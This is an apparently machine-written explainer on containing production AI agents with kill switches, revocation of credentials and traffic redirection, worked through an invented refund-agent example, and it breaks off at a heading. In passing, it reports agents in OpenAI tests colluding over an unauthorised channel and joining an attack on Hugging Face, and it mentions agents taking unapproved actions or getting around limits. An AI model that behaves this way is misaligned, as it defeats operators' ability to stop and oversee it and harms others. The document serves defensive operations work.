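# Kill switches and traffic redirection as containment for production AI agents

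## What containment means for an AI agent in production

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text. An agent is in production once real users or systems depend on it, and its production traffic is the requests, messages and queued jobs they send it. Containment means stopping an incident from causing more harm. The operator has to do this quickly, often before anyone knows what went wrong. Restoration means returning the agent to normal service afterward. An operator can contain an agent on suspicion but needs evidence before restoring it, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a mistaken restart.

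Operators contain agents mainly with kill switches and traffic redirection. A kill switch is a control, prepared in advance, that halts an agent or part of what it can do without a new software release. Traffic redirection sends the agent's incoming work to a fallback, which may be an earlier version, a simpler system or a team of people. The name "kill switch" comes from machinery. An emergency stop on a saw aborts the operation as fast as possible, even if that damages the saw, and is simple enough for a panicked operator or a bystander to use. The software version descends from the feature toggle, a condition in a program's code that selects between two versions of a function while the program runs. *Flipping Out*, an early account posted by Flickr in 2009, explains how engineers at the photo-sharing site kept unfinished features on the same servers as finished ones and used a setting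 to choose between them. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes long-lived toggles, already called kill switches, that operators used to turn off inessential features, such as a panel of recommendations, under heavy load. It also describes routers that choose a version for each request, so that a team can try new code on 1% of its users. Traffic redirection uses the same kind of router to move requests away from the new code.

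Stopping an AI agent may not stop the harm it causes, because that harm happens in other systems. Following a single request helps show where.

### One request, from customer to payment

An online shop, invented for this example, uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for her $80 back. Her message reaches a gateway, the software at the edge of the shop's systems that checks who sent each request and passes the request on. If the agent is busy, the message waits in a queue. It then goes to the harness, the software around the model that passes it tasks, runs its tool calls and holds the agent's access to other systems. For this request, the harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's refund policy and a description of the available tools.

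The model only returns text and cannot look anything up or pay anybody itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a request in a fixed format for the harness to run a named tool with given inputs. The first call might be to look up the customer's order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text the model has already received, and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model returns a call to refund $80 to the customer's card. The harness attaches the shop's credential (a secret key or token that proves to other systems that the sender has permission) and sends the instruction to a payment company. The payment company then moves the money, using computers that the shop does not run.

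The shop's agent decides 20 refund requests a minute. After somebody releases a faulty change, the agent wrongly pays 1 request in 10. The average wrong payment is $80, so the shop loses 20 × 1/10 × $80 = $160 a minute. The other 18 decisions each minute are correct, which makes the fault harder to notice and means that halting the agent also stops correct decisions. The faulty change could be a reworded instruction, a new version of the model or a renamed field in the order database, and someone watching the refund total could not tell which.

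### What carries on after the model stops

Switching off an AI agent is harder than switching off a chatbot, because an agent leaves a good deal behind. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written in 2026 with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, distinguishes generative AI, which makes text or images for people to use, from agents, which plan and act without needing a human step. Once a chatbot's model stops answering, nothing further happens unless a person acts.

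As Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out, an instruction to stop is worth little while the agent can still use its tools, and the harness determines which tools it can use. If a shop blocks an agent's model but leaves its payment key valid, any other program that holds the key can still pay refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against sharing keys among agents, mainly because keys can be stolen. Sharing also makes it harder to stop a single agent, since cancelling the key cuts off every agent that uses it. Withdrawing permission may not take effect at once, either. In one scenario in the Directorate's guide, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions for actions that should be checked afresh each time.

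Customers keep sending requests while the agent is down, and at the usual rate 1,200 will be waiting after an hour. If the agent restarts with the fault still in place, it will wrongly pay about 120 of them, or $9,600, so the stop will only have delayed the loss.

Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation. Whether the sub-agents stop along with their parent depends on how engineers built the harness. Agents can also work together when nobody designed them to. Homeland Security Newswire describes an episode from July 2026, investigated by the nonprofit METR, in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately during OpenAI's internal security tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took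 part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the episode doesn't show how often a shop's agents would do anything similar. Still, an operator who halts one agent should check whether others have taken up its work.

The last group is in-flight actions, which began before the stop and may still complete after it. If the shop halts its agent one second after the harness has sent a payment instruction, the payment company will probably still pay. A half-finished action can be harder to deal with than a finished one. If the money has gone out but the harness had no time to mark the claim as settled, the harness may find the claim still open when service resumes and pay it again.

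The Australian Government's *Decommission*, part of its technical standard for AI, requires agencies that permanently retire an agent to shut down its processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and resources. During an incident, however, an operator should preserve the logs and memory, because they are the best evidence of what went wrong.

### The phases of incident response

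Computer security teams had a sequence for handling incidents long before anyone deployed AI agents. The classic account is the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61). Revision 2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012, has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Eradication means removing whatever caused or sustained the incident, such as malware or a breached user account. The phases do not run strictly in order, since a team cleaning one infected machine often goes back to detection to look for others.

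*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide as Revision 3 because incidents had changed. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, while recovery now often takes weeks or months. The revision arranges the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Under the revision, teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them instead of waiting until the incident is over.

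Both revisions deal with cybersecurity incidents. The 2025 definition covers events that threaten information or systems without lawful authority, or that break security or usage rules. A refund agent that misjudges claims after a botched update, with no intruder involved, may not meet this definition. The phases still transfer well enough to agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends managing agent security within existing frameworks, including incident response. After preparation, the sequence is detect, contain, investigate, repair, restore and review.

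| Phase | NIST (2012) | Nelson and colleagues | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detection and analysis | Detect | An alarm or a member of staff picks up unusually high refunds |
| Contain | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond | The operator blocks payments or sends claims to staff |
| Investigate | Detection and analysis | Respond | Engineers trace the wrong refunds to the faulty change |
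| Repair | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond | Engineers correct the change |
| Restore | Containment, eradication and recovery | Recover | The agent goes back to deciding refunds, under closer monitoring |
| Review | Post-incident activity | Identify (improvement) | The shop works out how the change got through and what to do differently |

The 2012 guide puts containment, eradication and recovery into one phase, which makes it easy to treat them as one job. Nelson and colleagues give each its own entry. Containment prevents an incident from expanding, and eradication deals with its effects and the weaknesses behind it. Root-cause analysis is a separate task, and their entry on containment does not require it to come first. They also suggest letting software carry out some containment automatically, provided that people can still choose and perform the actions by hand.

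Recovery also requires the team to apply criteria for when to begin, based on what it knows or assumes about the incident, and to confirm afterwards that the systems are working normally. The team doesn't need a complete explanation of the incident to do this. The shop could reasonably restore its agent once tests show that the corrected version pays the right refunds, even if nobody yet knows how the people who approved the mistake missed it.

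Containing an incident first gives teams time to develop a proper remedy, according to NIST. Its examples of containment are shutting down a system, disconnecting it from a network and disabling certain functions. NIST also advises teams not to get caught up in identifying an attacker's machine, because the search can be slow and futile while the damage continues. Engineers who try to find the bug before stopping the agent make much the same mistake, and with agents the search is often harder. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and that when several agents contribute to one result, scattered logs make it hard to tell which of them caused an error.

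Containment can be mistaken for repair, especially when it works. If the shop sends all claims to last week's version of the agent, the wrong refunds stop and the incident seems over, but the new version still contains the faulty change and could be released again. It therefore helps to give a containment measure an expiry date. NIST's examples are an emergency workaround removed after four hours and a temporary one removed after two weeks.

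Stopping an agent may also fail to end the harm. NIST's 2012 guide describes a malicious program that keeps contacting another machine from a compromised computer. When the response team disconnects the computer, the contact fails and the program overwrites or encrypts the hard drive. A refund agent is unlikely to destroy data this way, but stopping it can leave payments half-finished, so an operator has to check that the harm has ended.

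The incident review is the fuller investigation into what happened, why, and what must change. NIST recommends meeting within several days of the end of a major incident to ask exactly what happened and when, how well staff followed the procedures, and what information they needed sooner. Stopping the agent cannot depend on completing this review, because the review also examines how the stop went.

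### Measuring a stop

A review should measure the containment time, which runs from the first harmful action to the last. It consists of the time spent detecting the problem, deciding what to do, executing the stop and letting in-flight actions end. Suppose the refund shop takes 20 minutes to notice the fault, 7 to decide what to do and 2 to operate the kill switch, and the last payments take 1 more minute to clear. The containment time is 30 minutes and, at $160 a minute, the loss is at most $4,800. The actual loss is slightly lower because no new payments begin in the final minute. A kill switch that worked instantly would shorten the containment time by 2 minutes, while an alarm that went off after 5 minutes would shorten it by 15.

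The other downside depends on the scope of the stop, which can be one request, one session, one agent, one customer or the whole fleet. If the shop halts the agent completely and has no fallback, it loses 18 correct decisions a minute to prevent 2 wrong ones. The suspicion may also be mistaken. Refunds might have jumped because a manufacturer recalled a faulty grinder, in which case the agent was right to pay. The shop would then have kept 20 customers a minute waiting because of a false stop, a containment that later proves unnecessary.

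## Choosing where and how widely to stop the agent

A refund request passes through a gateway, a queue, the harness, the model and a payment tool before any money moves, and an operator can interrupt it at any of these points. A stop near the start turns customers away but lets the agent finish what it has already started. A stop near the end blocks the payment but can leave the agent talking to customers about refunds it can no longer make. An operator will usually need more than one stop, and has to know how quickly each works and what it misses.

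### Where a stop can act

The simplest way to stop an agent is to refuse incoming traffic at the gateway. This takes effect once the gateway picks up the new setting, usually within seconds, but the agent still works through its open conversations and queued work. It also doesn't block work that arrives without a request, and many agents start when a trigger fires, for example when somebody updates a record. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to stop agents at the trigger, in software that companies use to run their workflows. The feature detects triggers that fire repeatedly on the same records, alerts staff, and can disable a trigger once its activity passes a threshold.

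An operator can also pause the job queue so that the harness collects no more jobs. The shop loses none of the waiting requests, but any job the harness has already collected continues, and ending it takes a separate control. Advice on ServiceNow Community, the company's user forum, is to cancel a stuck agent's in-progress executions and deactivate its trigger so that it doesn't start again.

The operator ends a running session by telling the harness to stop calling the model and stop running its tool calls. A harness that checks for this instruction before every round will stop within one round, unless it is waiting for a slow tool to finish. Killing the harness's process is faster, but sub-agents that run as separate processes keep running, and some hosting systems automatically restart a killed process.

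The model usually runs on a separate system, the inference service. If the operator blocks the harness's connection to it, the agent gets no new instructions after its current round. The harness may still run a tool call received just before the block, and a program that the agent started earlier can keep running without the model. The block also fails if the agent can reach another model. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) points out that tools that monitor only the network cannot detect an agent whose model runs on the same machine.

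A stop at an individual tool is narrower. The harness, or a gateway that carries all the tool calls, blocks calls to the refund tool from the next call onward, while order lookups continue. MintMCP, which sells such a gateway, offers a less selective version: one toggle rejects every tool call in the organisation, and open sessions fail on their next request. Neither version blocks calls that reach a tool by another route, and the model can still promise a customer a refund that the shop won't send.

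Cancelling a credential makes the outside service, such as a payment company, refuse the agent's instructions. This works even if the harness has failed to act on every other stop or an intruder has copied the key. The agent can still use any system that accepts a different credential. The refusals can take hours to begin, depending on the kind of credential.

Cutting an agent's network access stops its remote tools, remote models and messages to other machines all at once, including connections the operator didn't know about. Programs on the agent's own machine keep running, and an outside company will still carry out instructions it has already received. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for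 Agentic AI Systems*. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the centre wants organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, and warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough and that they may also need to quickly restrict its network access and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

Operators have good reason to prepare both a network block and a model block. An agent with a local model can keep changing local files if the operator blocks only the network, and a script that the agent has already started can keep sending data out if the operator blocks only the model.

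When agents work together, the operator also has to close the channels between them by making the others refuse the stopped agent's messages and clearing its entries from any shared task list. This takes effect on the next message, but agents that have already accepted a task will finish it. The operator can only close channels they know about, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack used an unauthorised one.

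### Why a revoked credential may keep working

Many agents prove who they are to an identity provider, a service that manages accounts, and receive an access token. The token is a temporary pass that the agent sends to other systems with each request, in place of a permanent key. Those systems can often check the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the identity provider. This saves time, but it means they may keep accepting a token after the identity provider has disabled the agent that holds it.

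Okta, a large identity provider, has a procedure for AI agents that it calls a kill switch. An administrator manually disables the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already holds remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

Access tokens from Microsoft's identity service last an hour by default. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now also offers continuous access evaluation, in which the identity service notifies other systems of events such as an administrator disabling an account, so that they can refuse a token before it expires. Microsoft aims for this to happen in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Because the system no longer relies on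 expiry, these tokens can last up to 28 hours. If an administrator changes a group's membership or an access policy without also revoking the sessions, the change may not take effect for up to a day.

Those figures mostly concern human users, and protection for software accounts is patchier. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, fast revocation for software covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's services, and excludes managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud manages for programs. In a trial described in michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, a tester deleted a program's account but could still use its token for up to 24 hours after Microsoft had issued it. The tester thought the documentation ruled this out. One undated trial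 can't establish how common such delays are, but it is a good reason for operators to time their own revocations.

Suppose the refund shop's payment company accepted tokens on similar terms, the harness was still running, and the shop could stop the agent only by disabling its account. At $160 a minute, the shop could lose another $2,400 during a 15-minute delay, $9,600 before a one-hour token expired, or $268,800 over 28 hours.

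Shorter token lifetimes reduce this loss. Microsoft lets customers choose lifetimes as short as 10 minutes, which would cap the loss at $1,600, although sessions that use continuous access evaluation ignore the setting. The NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. According to Turner, it also suggests using a proxy, a program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. The operator can then set the proxy to stop adding the credential, which takes effect on the next request even if the token hasn't expired.

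Access can also be slow to return. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled user, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account and Exchange takes 35 to 40. A mistaken stop made this way would last longer than the operator intended.

### How widely to stop

The software company MuleSoft sells a kill switch with four scopes: a single request, a session, one agent instance, or a whole tenant, meaning everything one organisation runs on a shared platform. The right scope depends on how far the fault extends. If a customer has talked the refund agent into ignoring its instructions, stopping that session may be enough. A faulty release affects every conversation, so the shop has to stop every copy of the agent running that release. If someone steals a key, the stop has to cover everything the key can open, including systems unrelated to refunds.

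A stop that is too narrow can appear to work. If the shop closes each session in which staff notice a wrong refund, those sessions stop causing harm, but the agent still pays 2 bad claims a minute in the others. Until the shop knows whether the cause is one manipulated conversation or a bad release, the stop has to be wide enough to cover both.

The available controls may not match the scope the operator wants. MintMCP's toggle covers the whole organisation and stops people as well as agents. Okta's procedure starts with one agent's record, but it also disables an authorisation server, so any other application that gets its tokens from that server will lose them too. CrowdStrike's kill switch prevents an agent from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, so the operator needs to know every machine where the agent could start.

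### Pausing, removing write permissions and terminating

Pausing an agent keeps its session in memory so that it can resume later. This preserves evidence and unfinished work, but the agent may resume with outdated information. For example, if a staff member refunds a customer for a broken grinder during the pause, the agent might issue the same refund again when it resumes.

Removing write permissions stops the agent from changing anything but still lets it look things up. The refund agent could still find orders and recommend decisions for staff to carry out. This is often the best choice when the agent's actions are harmful but its reading is not. It doesn't suit an agent that is leaking customers' data, because the agent could still read that data.

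Terminating the agent ends its process and discards anything the harness hasn't saved. It also leaves the most work unfinished. Termination suits an agent that keeps getting around milder limits, or one whose activity nobody can explain.

An operator may be able to let current work finish before stopping the agent. In a post published before its product launched, MuleSoft distinguished a soft stop, which lets in-flight work finish, from a hard stop, which cuts traffic at once. If each refund conversation lasts three minutes, the shop has about 60 open at any time. A soft stop would let the agent complete all of them, including about 6 wrong refunds totaling $480. That loss may be acceptable to avoid abandoning the 54 customers whose claims the agent is handling correctly. A soft stop would be reckless if the agent were deleting the order database.

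Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, arrange milder and harsher measures into a ladder. Most of them worked in model risk management at the bank Barclays, and their framework for supervising agents has four levels of containment:

1. Monitoring keeps the agent fully working while the system records more of its activity and people check high-risk decisions.
2. Planning intervention lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans and goals until a person has reviewed them.
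3. Tool restriction withdraws some tools and replaces others with safer versions, such as read-only access.
4. Execution isolation moves the agent into a controlled environment where its tools return realistic responses but do nothing.

Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that these measures fail to contain. They warn that stopping a trading agent partway through its work may leave the bank holding investments without the offsetting trades meant to limit its losses.

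Some steps of the ladder suit the refund agent better than others. Monitoring probably wouldn't stop the loss, since few people would class an $80 refund as a high-risk decision. Planning intervention would work much like a soft stop, and tool restriction would block the payments at once. If the agent were isolated while real customers were still connected, the imitation payment tool would report success and the agent would tell them their money was on its way. The shop would therefore have to send those customers to a fallback before isolating the agent.

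How strictly MI9 contains an agent depends partly on the agent's Agency-Risk Index. An assessor scores the agent from 0 to 3 on 12 criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it carries over from one session to the next). Adding the scores and dividing by 36 gives a number from 0 to 1, and higher-scoring agents face tougher containment for the same violation. The refund agent has fixed goals, uses its tools in a set order and keeps no information from one customer to the next. It might score 8, or 0.22 after dividing, which puts it in the lowest of four tiers even though it can send money out of the company. The index measures how independently an agent works and takes little account of how much damage it could do. An example in the appendix partly corrects this by also scoring the agent's context, with customer-facing and revenue work in the highest risk class.

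The evidence for MI9 comes from 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Versions of Google's Gemini model wrote the scenarios and the logs of agents misbehaving, then judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts while they were under way. The tests didn't include a working agent, so they provide little evidence of how well the four levels would contain one.

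Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, starts from the individual action, whereas MI9 restricts the whole agent. Most permission systems can only allow or deny a request. Tallam adds six "interruption primitives": pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify an action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back its effects. The shop could modify a refund by capping it at $20, or defer it until the warehouse has scanned the returned grinder. The system can step in at seven points, from planning to writing the audit record. One part of the system, the reasoning plane, makes each decision. Controls over the network, identities, machines and data then carry it out.

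The two designs overlap, since MI9's tool restriction is a form of narrowing and its human checks are a form of escalation. Only MI9 includes an isolated environment, and only Tallam's list includes rollback. Tallam's approach is more useful when only one kind of action is suspect, because the agent can continue the rest of its work. MI9's is more useful when nobody yet knows what the agent might do next.

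The two designs also treat sub-agents differently. Wang and colleagues track which agent created which, so that a restriction on the parent can spread to its sub-agents. In Tallam's design, a sub-agent can hold only permissions that everyone above it in the chain also holds, so narrowing the parent's permissions also narrows the sub-agent's, provided every tool checks the whole chain.

Tallam's design blocks an action unless every relevant control confirms that it has applied the decision, whereas Wang and colleagues would rather MI9's rule checks miss an occasional violation than halt legitimate work, which they consider the worse mistake in many businesses. A prototype of Tallam's decision-making core took less than ten microseconds per decision, but Tallam has not yet tested a full system on a live agent benchmark. A fast decision also can't shorten the time a payment company takes to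 stop honouring a token.

### What two commercial kill switches stop

MuleSoft and CrowdStrike both released kill switches for agents in 2026, and in both cases the headline claims are broader than the details. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch acts mainly at the model proxy, a gateway between agents and the models they use. When the product became generally available, MuleSoft claimed that a hard stop blocks an agent at every model proxy at once, that neighbouring agents refuse its requests, and that a single Restore command returns it to its exact previous state. In a post before the launch, MuleSoft had also promised that the switch would instantly revoke the agent's tokens.

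MuleSoft's product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower feature that works only on gateways customers manage themselves. An administrator must register each agent, link it to its model proxies and apply the kill switch policy to each proxy separately, so any proxy the administrator misses stays open. A person must review each suspicious agent and choose to quarantine it. The instructions cover stopping whole agents, but not stopping a single request or session, or revoking tokens.

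After the model is blocked, the harness can still run a tool call that it has already received. The Restore command may bring back the agent's earlier state, but it can't reverse a refund the agent has already issued.

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors agents through a program, called a sensor, on each computer. CrowdStrike says administrators can use the switch to terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from relaunching and cut off its access to their company's network.

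At launch, however, the switch terminated agents only at CrowdStrike's gateway for AI traffic, and the company promised termination on the computer itself "soon". A companion release described controls over what agents may access as still to come. It also listed support for agents in cloud services separately from the features available that day, so a business that runs its agent on rented servers would have to ask whether the switch covers it.

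In its sales pitch, CrowdStrike criticises network-only products because they watch traffic but can't stop an action on the computer. Much the same criticism applies to the launch version of its own switch until the company delivers termination on the computer.

### When the stop does more harm than the fault

A switch that stops everything can easily do more harm than the incident. MuleSoft says that on most platforms an operator can stop a misbehaving agent only by shutting down the software environment it runs in, which also takes the healthy agents there offline. The damage can also spread to people's work. Wang and colleagues warn that blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across an entire trading desk.

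Suppose the refund shop's website checkout uses the same payment key as the agent and takes $1,500 in sales a minute. Cancelling the key would prevent $160 a minute in wrong refunds but also block those sales. Some customers would come back later, but the shop would still probably lose more from cancelling the key than from the wrong refunds.

Sellers of selective switches reply that an operator can stop one agent and leave the rest running. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions several products advertised as doing this, including one from JetStream Security that disables single agents without disturbing other AI workflows. But a selective stop works only if the operator has a map of what each agent can reach, including its tools, keys and sub-agents and any agents that act on its messages. If the refund agent can also issue store credit,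 it may respond to a block on card payments by giving away credit instead. The map would also have shown that the checkout uses the same payment key.

MuleSoft claims that its system spares operators "the scramble to map out what else might be connected", because every agent carries a verified identity. A proxy can use that identity to recognize which agent is calling, but not to detect that the agent has a second key or passed its task to another agent an hour ago. Customers must also register every agent and link it to its proxies beforehand, according to MuleSoft's documentation, so they still do part of the mapping themselves.

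Precision also depends on identifying the right agent. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Mitiga has its own security products to sell, but the point holds for the refund shop, which took far longer to notice its fault than to operate the switch.

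A global switch is therefore still worth having for incidents in which the map is wrong or nobody can tell which agent is responsible. The operator can restore agents one at a time as staff clear them, which limits the disruption from stopping too many.

### Stopping the refund agent

The table sets out the shop's options for a faulty release, assuming 60 open claims and a payment key shared with the checkout.

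| Where the stop acts | What the shop does | When it takes effect | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming traffic | The gateway refuses new claims | Within seconds | Open claims and the queue |
| Job queue | The harness collects no more claims | On the next collection | The 60 open claims, about 6 of them heading for a wrong refund |
| Running sessions | The harness ends every conversation | Within one round | Sub-agents and payments already sent |
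| Inference service | A proxy blocks the agent's calls to the model | On the next call to the model | Tool calls that the harness has already received |
| Refund tool | The harness refuses refund calls | On the next refund | Conversations, order lookups and store credit |
| Payment key | The payment company cancels the key | At once, or after hours if a token must expire | Everything except payments, but the checkout fails too |
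| Network access | A firewall isolates the agent's machines | Within seconds | Local programs and payments already sent |
| Channels between agents | Other agents refuse its messages | On the next message | Tasks that they have already accepted |

For this fault, the shop should first block the refund and store credit tools for every copy of the agent. The agent can then keep looking up orders and drafting decisions, and staff can pay the claims they agree with. The agent should also tell customers that a person will confirm each refund, or it will keep making promises that the shop may not honour. If staff can't keep up with 20 claims a minute, the shop can also pause the queue.

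If refunds still appear after the block, the agent has a route to the payment company that the shop doesn't know about. The sensible next step is to isolate the agent's machines, which closes any unknown routes from them and leaves the checkout working. The shop should cancel the shared key only if the refunds continue, since something outside those machines must then be using it.

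## Redirecting traffic to something safer

After the shop blocks refunds, 20 claims a minute keep arriving and still need decisions. Traffic redirection sends these claims to a fallback. Redirection requires a router, the part of the gateway or harness that chooses a handler for each request, and a fallback with enough capacity for the requests it receives.

### How a router moves the work

The simplest router checks a flag, a stored setting with a value such as "new version" or "fallback", and sends each claim to the matching handler. It checks the flag again for every claim, so an operator who changes the flag redirects the next claim.

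Each server usually keeps its own copy of the flag, because asking a central store about every request would be slow. If the shop's servers update their copies every 30 seconds, up to 10 more claims can reach the faulty agent after the operator changes the flag, and about 1 of them will end in a wrong refund. A server that loses contact with the store may keep using the old value indefinitely. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, recommends making the fallback part of each request instead, because a shared flag can drift out of sync and leave requests unprotected without anyone noticing. An operator still needs a central flag to redirect a whole fleet, so it makes sense to have both, and to log which handler answered each claim so that servers still using the old value can be found.

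Weighted routing splits traffic between versions by percentage, for example to try new code on 1% of users. The router typically converts each customer's account number into a number from 0 to 99 and sends everyone below a cut-off to the new version, so the same customer gets the same version every time. To contain a fault, the operator sets the new version's share to zero. Lowering the share in steps gives the fallback time to start more servers, but the fault keeps costing money in proportion to the traffic still going to the faulty version. If the shop moved a quarter of its claims off the faulty version at once and another quarter every ten minutes, it would lose a further $2,400 before the last quarter moved.

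An operator can also write rules that divert only some requests. A rule may set a fixed condition, such as a refund above $100, or use a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts requests into categories. Anthropic runs classifiers on several of its models to catch requests that could help with a cyberattack, for example. When a classifier declines a request, the programmer's software can retry it on another Claude model. The programmer can let Anthropic pick that model based on the request's category, or name up to three models to try in order.

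Rules preserve more of the normal service than the other methods, but somebody has to know how to tell the bad requests from the good ones. Until the shop knows which claims the agent is getting wrong, it is safer to redirect everything and narrow the redirect later.

None of these methods redirects requests that don't pass through the router. Anthropic's fallback setting doesn't carry over to calls a tool makes to a model, so sub-agents need their own fallback. So do background workers and the code that retries failed requests. If the shop runs a nightly job to retry failed refunds, that job could still call the faulty version hours after the operator redirected every customer.

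Redirected requests can also be hard to detect. Anthropic's system returns a refusal as a successful response, so an alarm based on error counts will not go off. The company advises programmers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to raise an alarm when the counts diverge.

### Conversations already under way

Routers often keep a conversation with the handler that started it. Otherwise, a customer could describe her broken grinder to one version and get her answer from another. But in an incident, changing the flag may then affect only new conversations, leaving the shop's 60 open ones where they are. For a faulty release, the shop needs a router that also moves open conversations at the next message.

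Once a conversation has moved to the fallback model, Anthropic's system sends later messages straight to that model for about an hour, which avoids a fresh refusal at every turn. The company doesn't guarantee this and tells programmers that the system may retry the original model at any time. Retrying is acceptable when the original model is sound and a classifier checks each request, but an operator that distrusts the model itself has to stop requesting it.

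The fallback also needs the state of the conversation to carry on, and some of that gets lost. When one Claude model takes over from another in the middle of a streamed answer, it receives the text written so far but no unfinished tool calls, and it usually can't read the first model's recorded reasoning. Switching models also costs money, because each model has its own cache, a stored form of the conversation that saves processing it again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that building a new cache costs more than reading an existing one. Anthropic refunds the difference after most refusals, but a shop that moved its conversations for its own reasons would get no refund, because no model had refused.

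When a fallback takes over from a refund agent, the most important information to hand over is whether the money has already been sent. The transcript may not show a payment that was in progress when the fallback took over, so the fallback should check the payment company's records and refer any unclear case to staff.

The transcript can also pass the fault on to the fallback. If a customer tricked the agent with a message that looked like shop policy, the fallback will read the same message. If the agent has already promised a refund, the fallback may treat the promise as a decision already made. For a suspect conversation, the shop can hand over only the order number, the complaint and the payment status, so the fallback can make its own decision. The customer may have to repeat herself, but that is a minor inconvenience.

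### Choosing a fallback

The shop has six kinds of fallback to choose from.

| Fallback | What the customer gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the agent | Almost the usual service | It may share the fault, or no longer run |
| Weaker model | Decisions on most simple claims | It may misjudge difficult claims |
| Fixed rules | An instant decision on clear-cut claims | Unusual claims have to wait |
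| Read-only mode | Order details, and a decision once staff approve it | Staff may approve bad drafts without checking them |
| People | A decision from someone who can weigh an odd case | The queue grows if too many claims arrive |
| Plain notice | A message saying when to expect an answer | Nobody decides the claim, and customers may send it again |

Redirecting traffic to an earlier version suits a bad release, because that version was working until recently. Redirecting to a weaker model helps when the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. It does little for bad judgment, since a weaker model may misjudge even more claims and be easier to trick.

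Fixed rules are crude but predictable. The shop might automatically refund any claim under $50 from a customer who has made no other claim this year, and hold the rest for staff. It can then calculate the most it could lose to each customer. But people who discover the limit can exploit it by claiming $49.

Read-only mode depends on the person approving the agent's drafts. A busy employee who has just approved nine good drafts may approve a bad tenth without checking it carefully.

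A fallback should share as little as possible with the agent it replaces. The shop's earlier version probably uses the same model supplier, order database and payment tool as the new one, so a single outage could disable both. Fixed rules, people and a plain notice don't need a model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, lists fallbacks that work without AI among the safeguards proposed for when a stop fails. It also makes sense to put fallbacks in order, with the plain notice last because it has the least that can break.

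### How much the fallback can absorb

The refund agent handles 1,200 claims an hour. The shop has 30 staff who can take over, each deciding 10 an hour, so together they can handle 300, a quarter of the total. If the shop sent them every claim, the queue would grow by 900 an hour. After two hours, 1,800 customers would be waiting, and the staff would need six hours to clear those claims even if no more arrived.

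The shop can do better by sending the riskiest quarter of claims to staff and the remaining 900 an hour to last week's version of the agent. The 30 staff this takes, at $24 an hour each, cost $12 a minute. The earlier version makes mistakes too, and if it wrongly paid 1 claim in 100 at the usual $80, that would add another $12 a minute. The total of $24 a minute is still far below the $160 a minute that the faulty version loses, and such a cheap fallback makes it easier to act on suspicion alone.

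The shop needs a way to pick the riskiest quarter of claims without relying on the suspect agent's judgment. One option is to find the amount that a quarter of last month's claims exceeded and send any claim above it to staff. The router can apply that rule using the order record alone, and staff will handle the claims where mistakes would cost the most.

However, sending staff a full quarter of the claims leaves them no slack. Suppose the shop paused its queue for 15 minutes while it decided what to do, and 300 claims built up. Staff would receive a quarter of those, 75, while already fully occupied with new claims, so they would never catch up. If the shop instead sent them one claim in five, they would receive 240 new claims an hour and have time for 60 more. Their share of the backlog would also be 60, so they would clear it in an hour.

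Software fallbacks can run out of capacity in the same way. Suppliers limit the rate at which a customer can send requests to each model, and a fallback that has been idle may have a low limit. In Anthropic's system, if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its limit, the customer's program gets the original refusal back. A company that normally diverts 5% of its traffic and sizes its fallback to match would need 20 times that capacity to redirect everything.

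### What counts as an earlier version

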